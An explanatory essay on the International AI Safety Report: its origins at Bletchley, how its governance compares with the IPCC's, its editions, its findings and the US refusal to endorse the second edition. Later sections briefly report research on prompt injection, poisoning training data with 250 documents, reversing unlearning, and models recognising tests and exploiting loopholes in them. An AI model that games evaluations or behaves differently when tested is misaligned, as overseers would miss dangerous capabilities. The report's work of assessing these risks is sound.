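# The International AI Safety Report as an IPCC for AI

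## The climate-panel model and the commission at Bletchley Park, to November 2023

The International AI Safety Report is a scientific assessment, based on published research, of what general-purpose AI can do and what risks come with it. General-purpose AI can perform a wide variety of tasks, and includes the models behind chatbots and software agents. The UK government commissioned the report in November 2023, during an international summit at Bletchley Park in England. Its Chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner. An interim edition appeared in May 2024, a full edition in January 2025 and a second edition in February 2026.

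People often call the report an "IPCC for AI". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the UN body through which governments commission and approve assessments of climate science. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister who proposed the AI report, named the IPCC as his inspiration from the start. Whether the label fits depends mostly on procedure. The IPCC differs from most expert groups that summarise research in who picks its authors, who comments on its drafts and who has to agree before it publishes.

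### How the IPCC works

Two UN bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, founded the IPCC in 1988. Government representatives held its first session that November, and on 6 December the UN General Assembly endorsed the new body without a vote in its resolution *Protection of global climate for present and future generations of mankind* (1988). According to the IPCC's own history, its first task included a review of the science, recommendations, and possible elements of a future climate treaty. Today the IPCC (2024) calls its assessments relevant to policy but not prescriptive. Its authors may discuss what different responses would achieve, but they do not tell governments which to choose. The IPCC does no research of its own. Its authors assess published literature and use a defined vocabulary to state how certain each finding is.

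The IPCC has 195 member governments, and any country in the UN or the WMO may take part. Their representatives meet in plenary sessions, decide by consensus, and elect a Bureau that guides the scientific work. The 195 include the United States, although the Trump administration announced in January 2026 that it would withdraw. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* explains that there is no formal way to leave, because the IPCC is not a treaty, so a government that wants to leave just stops attending. US officials had already missed the plenary session of March 2025, their first absence since 1988. But 55 authors from American institutions are working on the current reports, because they were nominated through other channels.

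Governments help shape each report before anyone drafts it. A scoping meeting draws up an outline, and the member governments then decide whether to go ahead and, if so, agree on the scope, schedule and budget. In *Governmental Approval*, a study based partly on watching plenary sessions between 2014 and 2022, De Pryck argues that governments come to own an assessment through the whole process, not only through the final vote of confidence.

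Governments and accredited observer organisations then nominate experts as authors, and the Bureau of the relevant working group (physical science, impacts and adaptation, or cutting emissions) makes the selection. The Bureau may also pick people it knows through their publications. For the sixth assessment, the IPCC (2024) reports, it chose 743 authors and review editors from about 2,827 nominations. Under the rules, which the IPCC (2013) last amended at a session in Batumi, the Bureau should aim for a range of scientific views, a balance of men and women, a mix of newcomers and experienced authors, and normally two or more authors from developing countries. Experts from industry may serve. The IPCC does not pay any of the authors a salary.

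The drafts then go through several rounds:

1. Experts review the first draft, normally for eight weeks. The IPCC encourages every interested expert to comment, and for the fifth assessment people could register by declaring their own expertise.
2. The authors revise, and experts and governments review the second draft together. They also see a first version of the Summary for Policymakers, the short document that most officials will actually read.
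3. Governments send a last round of written comments on the summary.
4. Governments meet in plenary session, approve the summary and accept the chapters behind it.

The IPCC (2024) counted 206,478 review comments on its sixth assessment, fewer than 14,000 of them from the last round, which was for governments only. Authors must reply in writing to every comment on the first and second drafts, and review editors, normally two to four per chapter, check that the authors properly consider the substantive ones. When the finished report comes out, the IPCC publishes the drafts, comments and replies, so outsiders can see who asked for a change and how the authors responded.

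The last step, line-by-line approval, has no real counterpart in ordinary scientific publishing. The participating governments must agree on every sentence of the summary, with the authors present to ensure that any change stays consistent with the chapters. The IPCC (2024) distinguishes this "approval" from two weaker kinds of endorsement. Governments "accept" the chapters when they agree, without going through the text in detail, that it gives a comprehensive, objective and balanced view, and the cover must then carry a notice to that effect. For the synthesis report, which combines the working groups' findings, governments "adopt" the longer text section by section and approve its summary line by line. The rules allow five to seven working days for this, for a summary of five to ten pages and a longer text of thirty to fifty.

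Governments might weaken the science, but the rules offer some protection. The lead authors remain responsible for the chapters, and anyone can compare those chapters with the summary. The best reason to accept the procedure's drawbacks is probably that a government that has agreed to a sentence in plenary will find it awkward to dispute the same sentence later in a treaty negotiation.

A major drawback of the IPCC model is its slowness. The IPCC publishes a full assessment every five to seven years. The first cycle took under two years, from November 1988 to August 1990, according to the dates in Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the current standoff. The sixth ran from October 2015 to March 2023, partly because of delays caused by the pandemic. The seventh began in July 2023, and more than three years later governments still have not agreed when its three main reports should appear. Dozens of countries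 want them in 2028, in time for the next review of progress under the Paris Agreement. Others, including India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia, want a slower schedule, arguing that poorer countries need longer to publish research and review drafts. De Pryck told Carbon Brief that she saw obstruction in this, but also legitimate concerns about who gets to take part. In October 2026, a sixth session in a row ended without a deal. In early December, governments agreed the 2027 budget but again postponed the decision on dates, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

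A panel on AI probably could not work at this pace. A seven-year cycle ending in November 2023 would have begun before researchers published the transformer, the neural-network design that modern chatbots use.

### Earlier calls for a panel on AI

Canada and France proposed a climate-style panel for AI before Sunak did. In December 2018 they announced plans for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, which would bring together experts from science, industry, civil society and government, and guide the adoption of AI in ways consistent with human rights. But when it started work in June 2020, as the Global Partnership on AI, it concentrated more on practical projects than on regularly assessing the science. At the time of the Bletchley summit, no body was yet doing that assessment globally, and the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023)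 grouped the Partnership with organisations doing "applied research and practical activities".

Two more calls for such a body followed in the weeks before the summit. On 13 September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, used her State of the Union address to ask for an AI body similar to the IPCC, covering both risks and benefits and including scientists, technology companies and independent experts. In October Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who by then ran the AI company Inflection, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, argued for a similar body in the *Financial Times*. With several others they then proposed an International Panel on AI Safety. They wanted an independent, expert-led body that would tell governments what AI systems could currently do and make evidence-based predictions about what was coming. Making predictions goes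 beyond summarising literature, and it reflects a difference between AI and climate science, because much of what a government would like to know about AI concerns systems nobody has built yet.

### From Sunak's proposal to the commission

Sunak made his own proposal at the Royal Society in London on 26 October 2023, a week before the summit closed. He argued that governments needed a shared understanding of the risks to work together on them, and that they did not yet have one. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, took the IPCC as inspiration and proposed "a truly global expert panel", nominated by the countries and organisations attending the summit, to publish a "State of AI Science" report. In the same speech he said that the UK would not rush to regulate, and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. An assessment suited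 this position because it gave governments something to do together in the meantime. He also acknowledged that some experts thought humanity might lose control of AI while others thought this would never happen, a dispute the panel would have to handle.

The summit met on 1 and 2 November, with about 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society. On the first day, the attending countries, including China and the United States, agreed the Bletchley Declaration, which committed them to building a shared scientific understanding of the risks. On the second day, Sunak (2023) announced in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* that Bengio would chair the first report. He said the idea was "inspired by the way the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change was set up". He added that every country had committed to nominate experts and that the UN Secretary-General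 supported the plan.

The terms are in a one-page statement of the same day, the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). (Its subtitle calls it a statement by the chair, which here means the UK as chair of the summit and not Bengio.) They were these:

- The report would summarise the best existing research and identify priorities for further work. It would not produce new material.
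- Its scope would be narrow: the capabilities and risks of "frontier AI", the government's term for the most advanced models of the day.
- It would make no policy or regulatory recommendations, though it should help to inform policy at home and internationally.
- Bengio would lead a diverse group of AI academics. An Expert Advisory Panel, with representatives of the attending countries and other partners, would advise them.
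- The UK would provide the Secretariat.
- Publication would come before the next AI Safety Summit. That was a tight deadline, because, as the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023) announced, South Korea would co-host a small virtual summit within six months, with a full meeting in France a year on.
- The analysis would inform the UN's AI Advisory Body, a group of experts then working on recommendations for the international governance of AI.

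The first and third terms could have come from the IPCC, but the second is narrower. IPCC assessments cover the physical science, the social and economic effects and the possible responses, whereas the UK asked for a review of frontier AI models and their dangers. According to the UK government's summary, some participants at the summit suggested that wider effects on democracy, human rights and equality might also be an urgent threat, and many wanted action on present harms alongside frontier risks.

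In his Royal Society speech a week earlier, Sunak had described a panel of nominated experts that would itself publish the report. Under the terms of 2 November, Bengio and a group of academics would write it. The countries' representatives would only advise, whereas in the IPCC governments nominate potential authors. The statement also did not cover approval, and it remained unclear whether governments could change or block a sentence until the report's rules of February 2024.

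The report had little legal basis, since no treaty or UN resolution founded it. Britain's science and technology department commissioned Bengio. The other governments "agreed to support" the report in one of the UK's documents and "welcomed" the British initiative in another, and their digital ministers committed to working together on it. The IPCC has no treaty either, but two intergovernmental organisations created it and the General Assembly endorsed it within weeks, so no single government can wind it up. Sunak told the summit that "the whole international community" had agreed to the report, but the statement lists 29 countries and the European Union, while the IPCC has 195 members. The provision for "other partner countries" left room for more to join the advisory panel.

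The advantage of this arrangement was speed. The UK went from a proposal to a named Chair in seven days, while the IPCC's founding governments needed seven months to agree a timetable for their first assessment, the fastest they ever agreed one. The disadvantage was that any later edition would depend on governments choosing to continue. The statement expressed a hope of sustaining a shared understanding as AI improved, but it provided for only one report, with no schedule for a second and no budget beyond the UK's promise of a Secretariat. AI had no scientific panel backed by the UN General Assembly until August 2025.

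## The report's rules, its advisory panel and the interim edition of May 2024

On 1 February 2024, three months after the Bletchley summit, the British government decided that the Chair, Yoshua Bengio, would have the final say over the report and that no government could change or block a sentence of it. Its November statement had not settled this question. The rules are in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a list of 33 points. They covered a single report in two instalments, due in spring and at the end of 2024, and left open what would happen after that.

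### How the rules divide the work

The Chair has final authority over the report's scope and content, including the wording of the final version. He appoints the writers and the senior advisers who guide them. The report names both groups, and they share credit for it. Under the rules, he should seek a range of views and backgrounds, but nobody else has to approve his choices.

Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel, which meets at least twice during the work on each report, with Bengio presiding. Its members comment on drafts, and the Secretariat collates the comments and coordinates the edits. When members disagree, the Chair and Secretariat first try to bring them to a consensus. If the meetings do not produce one, the Chair decides. Members then see a near-final version, and anyone who still objects may have the objection noted in a footnote or an appendix. The rules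 provide for no vote, and an objector cannot hold up publication.

The UK kept some influence over the report. Its Secretariat organises the panel and advises the Chair on whom to appoint as writers and how to make the text suitable for policymakers. The British Crown owns the copyright in both instalments. Bengio wrote in his foreword to the interim edition that it had been important to him that the government agreed to "complete independence" for the scientists.

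Accounts differ on who set these rules. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) says that the UK set them unilaterally. The UK government (2025) later described the report's principles and procedures as agreed by the Chair and the panel. Both may be right, since the government published the rules on the day it announced the panel's members, and the panel could have endorsed a text British officials had already written.

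The rules also allow high-quality sources that have not been peer reviewed, because the field moves quickly. The interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), lists the criteria for quality. A good source makes an original contribution, engages with earlier work, discusses objections in good faith, describes its methods and points out its limitations. It should also have been influential among scientists. That last criterion is awkward here, since a two-month-old result may matter a great deal but have had no time to influence anyone.

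### Who sits on the Expert Advisory Panel

Each participating government picks its own nominee, and the rules set no qualifications. The 2024 panel had 32 members, from 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations. (The rules refer to 31 "nations" plus the UN, which is correct only if the EU counts as a nation.) The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, had also nominated a member by the time of the full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which brought the panel to 33 seats. Not all of them were always filled, and the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice on the panel, as it stood in July 2025, still shows no nominees for Australia and the Philippines. The United States was absent from the second edition, whose panel the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes only as "nominees from over 30 countries and international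 organisations".

The word "expert" in the panel's name covers lawyers and administrators as well as scientists. China nominated Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, and the UN nominated Amandeep Gill, the Secretary-General's envoy on technology. Japan nominated Hiroaki Kitano, Sony's chief technology officer, and Spain nominated Nuria Oliver, who directs a research institute in Alicante. The United States nominated Saif Khan, a Commerce Department official, but by July 2025 a deputy general counsel at the department had taken the American seat. Going by the affiliations in the interim edition, more than half of the 32 members worked for governments, public agencies or intergovernmental bodies.

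It is less clear whether these people speak for their governments. They are "nominated representatives" under the rules, and the UK expects them to promote the findings at home. When the interim edition came out, the UK government presented it in *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight* as research "supported by over 30 nations". But according to the edition's disclaimer, the text does not represent the views of the Chair or any of the supporting governments.

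### The interim edition

The government published the interim edition on 17 May 2024, about six months after commissioning it, and Bengio delivered it at the Seoul summit on 22 May. It was supposed to give the governments there a common starting point for their discussions.

Seventy-five experts contributed, including the panel, 26 senior advisers, among them Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, and a writing group of 16. Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center was the lead writer, and Sören Mindermann of Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal, was the scientific lead. Bengio took no input from private-sector representatives, to avoid conflicts of interest. Despite this rule, Kitano of Sony stayed on the panel because governments chose its members. Two senior advisers, Pascale Fung and Paul Christiano, had contributed before taking jobs at Meta and the US AI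 Safety Institute, respectively. Bengio acknowledged that excluding companies was a drawback, because they had driven most of the recent advances, and he invited them and civil society groups to submit evidence for the full edition.

According to the interim report, developers were increasing the computing power used to train leading models about fourfold each year, and the training data 2.5-fold. Better algorithms were also making each unit of computing 1.5 to 3 times as productive each year. If this continued, by the end of 2026 developers would train some models with 40 to 100 times the computing power used for the largest models of 2023. Some experts thought a slowdown in the growth of AI capabilities was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or even likely. They disagreed mainly about whether problems such as unreliability could be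 fixed with more resources and refinements of existing techniques, or would require new breakthroughs.

The writers sorted the risks into three classes:

- Malicious use includes scams, fake sexual images, disinformation, hacking and help with weapons. The evidence was best for scams and fakes. The writers found no substantial evidence yet that AI could automate sophisticated hacking, and no clear evidence that the models of the time helped anyone obtain a dangerous pathogen more easily than the internet did. They added that researchers had hardly assessed larger future threats.
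- Malfunctions include products that do not work as users expect, biased outputs, and loss of control, in which society can no longer meaningfully constrain AI systems even when they are clearly causing harm. There was broad consensus that AI in 2024 was not capable enough for this. Experts disagreed about how plausible it was for later systems, and about when it might happen.
- Systemic risks come from wide adoption. They include job losses, the concentration of AI development in a few Western countries and China, energy use, and threats to privacy and copyright. If many banks or hospitals relied on the same few systems, one bug could disrupt them all at once.

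Technical safeguards existed for many of these risks, but none gave strong assurance against harm. For example, developers trained models to resist misuse, but attackers could typically still weaken these safeguards with low to moderate effort. Developers also could not explain in any detail why a model produced a particular output.

The writers traced the disagreement over these risks partly to different expectations of what people would do to limit them and how well those efforts would work. This makes a consensus harder to reach, because laboratory results cannot settle how governments and companies will behave.

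Only one panel member used the right to record a dissent. Ciarán Seoighe, then at Science Foundation Ireland, thought the tone "excessively negative". He worried that readers would conclude that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that this would weaken the report's effect on policymakers. He also asked for future editions to cover effects on education and democratic processes, possible regulatory approaches, and human rights assessments before deployment. He called leaving out these assessments a significant omission. In an interview with Silicon Republic, he said that much of the experts' disagreement was about how far and how fast the risks might develop.

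The other 31 members may have stayed silent because the consultation worked. Zeng said that the writers had taken up his major suggestions, at different levels, from the beginning to the final version. But members who disagreed may also have stayed silent, because they had little to gain from an appendix and the timetable was very short. Outsiders cannot check which explanation is right, because the rules do not require the Secretariat to publish the panel's comments or the replies to them, although the IPCC publishes its own.

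### The rules side by side

The organisers invited the comparison with the IPCC. The UK government's *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, the press release that accompanied the rules, described the principles as "inspired by best practice in similar initiatives such as those of the IPCC". Bengio called the project "inspired by" the IPCC in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, a post on his website. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin saw the interim edition as "an apparent attempt to emulate that model". Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) also described the full edition as "inspired by" the IPCC, but wrongly stated that governments and international organisations had nominated all 96 experts. They had nominated only the panel.

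The table sets the rules of February 2024, and the way Bengio's team applied them, against the procedures in the IPCC's *Preparing Reports*.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Founding authority | Two UN bodies, with the endorsement of the General Assembly | The UK government, with the support of the countries at Bletchley |
| Membership | 195 governments; any UN or WMO member may join | 30 countries, the EU and the UN in 2024; the OECD by January 2025 |
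| Who picks the authors | A Bureau that governments elect, mostly from nominations by governments and observer organisations | The Chair |
| Who approves the text | Governments, line by line for the summary | The Chair; panel members may record dissent |
| Review | Expert reviewers, then experts and governments together, then governments again; the IPCC publishes comments and replies | Panel members and senior advisers; no open review of the interim edition and no duty to publish comments |
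| Cycle length | Five to seven years | Six months for the interim edition, then about a year between full editions |
| Evidence standard | Priority to peer-reviewed work; authors may use other literature if they check its quality | "High-quality" sources, with or without peer review |

The evidence standards are fairly similar, since the IPCC also accepts government and industry reports. The large differences are in who chooses the authors and who approves the text. The IPCC gives both powers to governments or to people they elect, while the British rules give them to one scientist whom the UK appointed.

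The UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation may be a better match among international bodies. Pouget and colleagues describe it as a model with lighter government involvement. Governments supply it with data, commission its reports and review the drafts, but they do not approve them. The General Assembly later gives the reports legitimacy by passing resolutions that acknowledge them. Pouget and colleagues doubted that this model would work as well for AI, which changes quickly and is closely tied to economics and security. Radiation science is fairly stable, and the committee has only 31 member countries and does not address the economic benefits of nuclear technology.

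### Should governments approve the text?

The main objection to the report's design is that a government is free to ignore a text it never agreed to. The IPCC holds that its members' endorsement underpins the authority of its assessments. In a 2025 working paper for SWP, a German foreign-policy institute, Geden and colleagues write that delegates in the UN climate talks, which also run on consensus, usually do not question the agreed view. Pouget and colleagues conclude that scientific rigour is not enough to win political acceptance. They also think negotiating a text is useful in itself, because the officials who do it go on to meet in other forums and make policy at home.

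The argument against approval is that it would slow the report and make it somewhat less independent. Pouget and colleagues also write that government involvement slows the work and that political interests can dilute the findings, particularly where the science is uncertain, as when authors have to say how likely a future scenario is. A lot of what governments want to know about AI is uncertain in this way. An analysis published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) in the United States describes a more general dilemma, in which too much government involvement damages scientific credibility, but complete isolation from governments makes the findings irrelevant to them.

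According to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy (2025)*, which looks to the IPCC for lessons on AI, the IPCC's scientists can veto any change to the summary that does not reflect the scientific consensus. This should prevent governments from inserting false claims, but they can still have accurate ones left out. For example, EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reports that Finland wanted the IPCC's latest synthesis report to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change. Saudi Arabia objected, and the line did not appear in the summary.

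Speed is a strong argument against requiring government approval, but it is easy to overstate. The IPCC's approval session takes only about a week of its long cycle, so governments could in principle approve a short summary on AI without adding years to the work. Deadlock is probably the bigger danger. If the United States and China had both needed to accept every sentence about loss of control or military uses, the interim edition of May 2024 might have been very bland or never published.

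The benefits of approval would also have been smaller for AI. Agreed wording on climate is useful because governments use it in a permanent negotiation, and in 2024 they had nothing comparable on AI. Approval also does not commit a government forever, as the planned American withdrawal from the IPCC shows. Leaving the final text to the Chair was reasonable for a first report that had to be written in six months. It becomes harder to defend once governments begin negotiating over AI and need findings that the other parties have already accepted.

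Pouget and colleagues would avoid the choice by producing two reports. Governments and scientists would work together for several years on a broad UN assessment similar to the IPCC's. Independent scientists would continue to write a narrower report on advanced AI at least once a year, with a permanent home and more countries involved. A single report could also combine the two approaches. In *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed that a UN panel have an advisory council whose members could add dissenting footnotes, much as Bengio's panel can, and could also amend the text by a two-thirds majority. No single country could then keep a sentence out, as Saudi Arabia did. But a government that lost such a vote would be no more committed to the result than it is under Bengio's rules.

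## The full report of January 2025 and the second edition of February 2026

The first full edition appeared on 29 January 2025, shortly before the next summit, in Paris. Ninety-six experts contributed, up from 75 for the interim edition. Bengio had kept companies out of the interim edition, but this time 14 of them, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu, reviewed a draft, as did 19 civil society groups and research institutes. The writers considered their comments but did not have to accept them.

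### What the January 2025 edition found

The edition addressed three questions: what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses, and what techniques can reduce those risks. It described the technology's benefits as vast but deliberately left them out.

The largest advances since May 2024 were in science and programming, where AI had reached expert level on some tests. Companies were also investing heavily in agents, systems that plan and act with little or no human supervision. If recent trends continued, by 2030 developers would train some models with 10,000 times the computing power used for the largest model of 2023. The report also described inference scaling, a newer way to improve performance in which a trained model uses more computing power on each problem, for example by writing out intermediate steps before it answers.

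The three classes of risk (malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks) stayed the same. The January 2025 report separated well-established harms, such as scams, fake sexual images, biased outputs and privacy violations, from risks for which evidence was only gradually emerging. The assessment of biological weapons changed most. The May 2024 report had found no clear evidence that AI gave more help than the internet. The January 2025 report cited experiments in which a model sometimes wrote better plans for producing such weapons than human experts with internet access did. One leading company had raised its own assessment of the biological risk from "low" to "medium". But producing such weapons would still take substantial resources and expertise, and the report could not assess the risk fully because much of the relevant research is classified.

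The report found that safeguards existed for all the established harms, but that no combination of them fully solved any of the problems.

The report recorded disagreement instead of a finding on several points. As in the interim edition, experts could not agree on how fast capabilities would advance. Some thought large-scale harms such as AI-enabled biological attacks were decades away, while others thought they could come within a few years. Some considered loss of control implausible in the next several years, some considered it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but thought it deserved attention because the damage could be so severe. Many economists expected new jobs to offset some or all of the jobs lost to automation, but the report did not treat this as settled.

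### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report described an "evidence dilemma" for governments that have to act amid these disagreements. Measures based on thin evidence may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary. But if governments wait for better evidence, they may leave society unprepared or find that it is too late to act, particularly if capabilities jump suddenly.

They pointed to two arrangements that might make it less severe. A developer or regulator can decide in advance which safeguards to add if tests produce new evidence of a danger, or a developer can be required to provide evidence that a model is safe before releasing it. The first arrangement postpones the burden of a safeguard until there is some reason for it, but it only works if the tests detect the danger in time.

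The idea of an evidence dilemma is not quite neutral, because it draws governments' attention to the downside of waiting. But it also covers the downside of acting too soon, and the writers did not tell governments which mistake to prefer, so it stays within the ban on policy recommendations. Others have since adopted the idea. The UN's scientific panel on AI described the same problem in its preliminary report of July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

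### The note on o3

The January 2025 edition was out of date before it was published. The writers finished it on 5 December 2024. Later that month, OpenAI announced early test results for a new model, o3, which did much better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. On one abstract reasoning test, it reached a level that many experts, including Bengio, had until recently thought out of reach.

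Bengio added a two-page note at the front of the edition. He wrote that the results suggested progress might stay fast or accelerate, and that inference scaling might overcome some earlier limits. He also warned that AI had gained capabilities since the team wrote its risk assessments. But nobody outside OpenAI could yet say how o3 would perform on open-ended work, so he did not revise the assessments.

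He could do this because the Chair has the final say over the text. An IPCC chair who wanted to add a similar warning to a summary that governments had already approved would presumably have to ask them to approve the change.

### Reception in Paris and later official use

The British and French ministers responsible for AI said in a joint foreword to the edition that there would be "no adoption of this technology without safety". At the previous summit, in Seoul, governments and companies had agreed to use the February summit in Paris to define thresholds beyond which AI risks would be unacceptable. Instead, as the Nigerian broadcaster TVC News reported, the speeches, including that of the host, Emmanuel Macron, were mostly about economic opportunity. An opinion piece in The Straits Times said that the French had largely set the tone, but that American pressure was the main reason discussions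 of risk moved to side meetings.

Sixty countries signed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, according to the technology site eWeek, but the United States and the United Kingdom declined. The UK still continued to host the report's Secretariat. There is little sign that the report influenced the summit's decisions, although one of its main purposes was to inform the summit.

Some governments have helped circulate the report. The UK published the executive summary in Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish, which with English are the official languages of the UN. Australia put the *International AI Safety Report 2026* on a government website and named its panel member, Liming Zhu of the national science agency. This shows that officials consider the report worth reading, but not that they based any law or regulation on it. Such influence is hard to trace because the report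 contains no recommendations that a legislature could adopt.

### The Key Updates of October and November 2025

The original commission covered only one report. After it appeared, the participating countries agreed that the UK would provide the Secretariat until they settled on a long-term international home, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Bengio would stay as Chair for 2025. The report moved to its own website, and two new lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, took over the drafting.

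The team also began supplementing the yearly report with Key Updates, which are short reports on whatever has changed most since the last full edition. Bengio explained in the foreword to the first one, *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), that important changes in AI could happen within months or even weeks. The IPCC also publishes special reports between its full assessments, but governments approve their summaries line by line, as they do for the full assessments.

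The first update, in October 2025, was about capabilities. Developers had found that models improved considerably when rewarded for solving problems correctly, whereas earlier training had mostly rewarded them for following instructions and conversing well. The resulting "reasoning models" write out long chains of intermediate steps. In July 2025 several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

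Bengio and colleagues also reported progress on longer tasks, measured by the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, in terms of how long it takes a human, at which an AI system succeeds half the time. For software engineering and reasoning tasks, it had risen in a year from 18 minutes to more than two hours. They were cautious about what such numbers meant for ordinary work. In one study, reasoning models' scores fell by as much as 65% when researchers rephrased the questions. AI had also had little effect so far on overall employment and wages.

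Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) pointed out in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that much of the improvement had come without larger training runs. A regulation that applies only above a certain amount of training compute may therefore miss a model that improved in other ways.

The November update, *International AI Safety Report 2025: Second Key Update* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), dealt with safeguards. Developers were increasingly combining imperfect protections so that one might stop what another missed. They had also made models harder to manipulate with prompt injection, in which an attacker uses inputs designed to get around a model's safeguards, but an attacker with ten tries still succeeded about half the time. Attackers could also plant hidden behaviours in a model by adding as few as 250 malicious documents to its training data.

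Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were less than a year behind the best closed ones. Researchers had tried to make such models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but retraining them on fewer than 100 examples could reverse this. At least 12 companies, more than twice as many as a year earlier, had published frameworks describing how they would test their models and manage serious risks.

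### The second edition

The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026, in time for a summit in Delhi later that month. More than 100 experts contributed, and they used evidence published before December 2025. Much of what they found was already in the Key Updates, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) added several things:

- Agents could now reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before.
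- At least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, but in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America probably fewer than 10% of people used AI.
- Criminals and groups associated with states were using AI in real cyberattacks. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.
- Overall employment had not fallen, but demand for people early in their careers had weakened in some exposed occupations, such as writing.
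- Models more often recognised when someone was testing them and exploited loopholes in the tests, so developers might miss a dangerous capability before release.

The last finding is probably the most important, because it affects the evidence for many of the others. The first edition had described a response to the evidence dilemma in which test results trigger new safeguards, and this finding also weakens that response.

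However, the press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026), described AI as able to complete programming tasks that take a human "multiple hours". Both figures can be right, since a system that reliably completes half-hour tasks may sometimes complete tasks that take several hours. But a minister who read only the press release would have got a much higher figure.

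### Forecasts and a narrower scope

For the second edition, the OECD developed four scenarios for 2030, ranging from stagnation to faster progress. The Forecasting Research Institute helped forecast capabilities. Bengio and colleagues considered it plausible that progress would slow down, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI began to speed up AI research. If the current pace held until 2030, AI would be able to complete well-defined software projects that take engineers several days.

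Including named scenarios stretched the terms set in 2023, under which the report was to summarise existing research and produce nothing new. The change was sensible, because policymakers mostly want to know about systems that do not exist yet, and a named scenario is more useful to them than a statement that progress could be anything from slow to extremely rapid.

The other change was to concentrate on "emerging risks", defined as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The second edition no longer covers bias, environmental impacts, privacy or copyright. It also drops the 2025 report's separate sections on the concentration of the AI market and on the gap in AI research between rich and poor countries. One of the new sections covers human autonomy and includes evidence that relying on AI may weaken people's critical thinking.

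Bengio and colleagues gave two reasons for the narrower scope. First, the evidence dilemma is worst where scientific understanding is most limited, so a careful assessment is most useful there. Second, other bodies, including the UN's new scientific panel, were going to assess the broader effects. This scope is also closer to the review of frontier AI that the UK had originally asked for in November 2023.

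But the dropped subjects matter a great deal to some of the governments involved. In his foreword to the second edition, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote that for India and the Global South, AI safety is closely tied to inclusion, and that fair access to computing power and data is essential. The 2025 edition had examined unequal access to both in its section on the research gap.

### The United States withholds its support

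The US took part from the beginning, and the 4 July 2025 membership list of Bengio's panel still includes an American, Abby Warren of the Commerce Department. The second edition does not list the US. According to Bengio's web page for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there were 29 nominating countries, plus the UN, the OECD and the EU.

Bengio confirmed that the US had commented on earlier versions and then declined to sign the final one. The Commerce Department did not respond when a journalist asked about the decision, so it is unclear whether American officials objected to something in the text or did not want their country's name on an international document.

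The second explanation fits what else the administration was doing. In September 2025 American officials strongly opposed every multilateral initiative on AI governance at the UN Security Council, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. In January 2026 the US left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization, and announced that it would leave the IPCC. However, this evidence is circumstantial. The Safety Report sets no rules, and officials who only disliked multilateral governance had no obvious reason to spend time commenting on drafts.

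The refusal did not change or delay the report, because panel members advise the Chair but do not approve the text. Under the IPCC's rules, the US could have held up the summary. But the report lost the support of the country where most of the leading AI companies are based, and nobody can hold American officials to findings they never endorsed. Bengio said the report did not depend on US support, but "the greater the consensus around the world, the better".

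### Objections to the content

Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish panel member, had objected to the negative tone of the interim edition. In what looks like a reply, the next edition ends its key findings by warning against fatalism, and says that the decisions of societies and governments will determine what happens with AI.

His request for wider coverage was less successful, since the second edition narrowed its scope. The writers answered that other bodies cover these subjects, which is reasonable as long as those bodies do it equally well. A single report that covered everything would be longer and take more time to produce.

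Some AI researchers think the most extreme risks do not deserve serious attention. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, has dismissed warnings that AI could threaten humanity's existence as "complete B.S.", though he was not speaking about the report. The report includes such skeptical views. It states that current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control, and it describes how far experts disagree about later ones. Its contributors include Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists known for arguing that AI will change society gradually. Going by the tables of contents, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control took up about a quarter of the risk chapter in 2025 and about two fifths in 2026, so the objection that the report gives these dangers too much weight is stronger against the second edition than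 the first.

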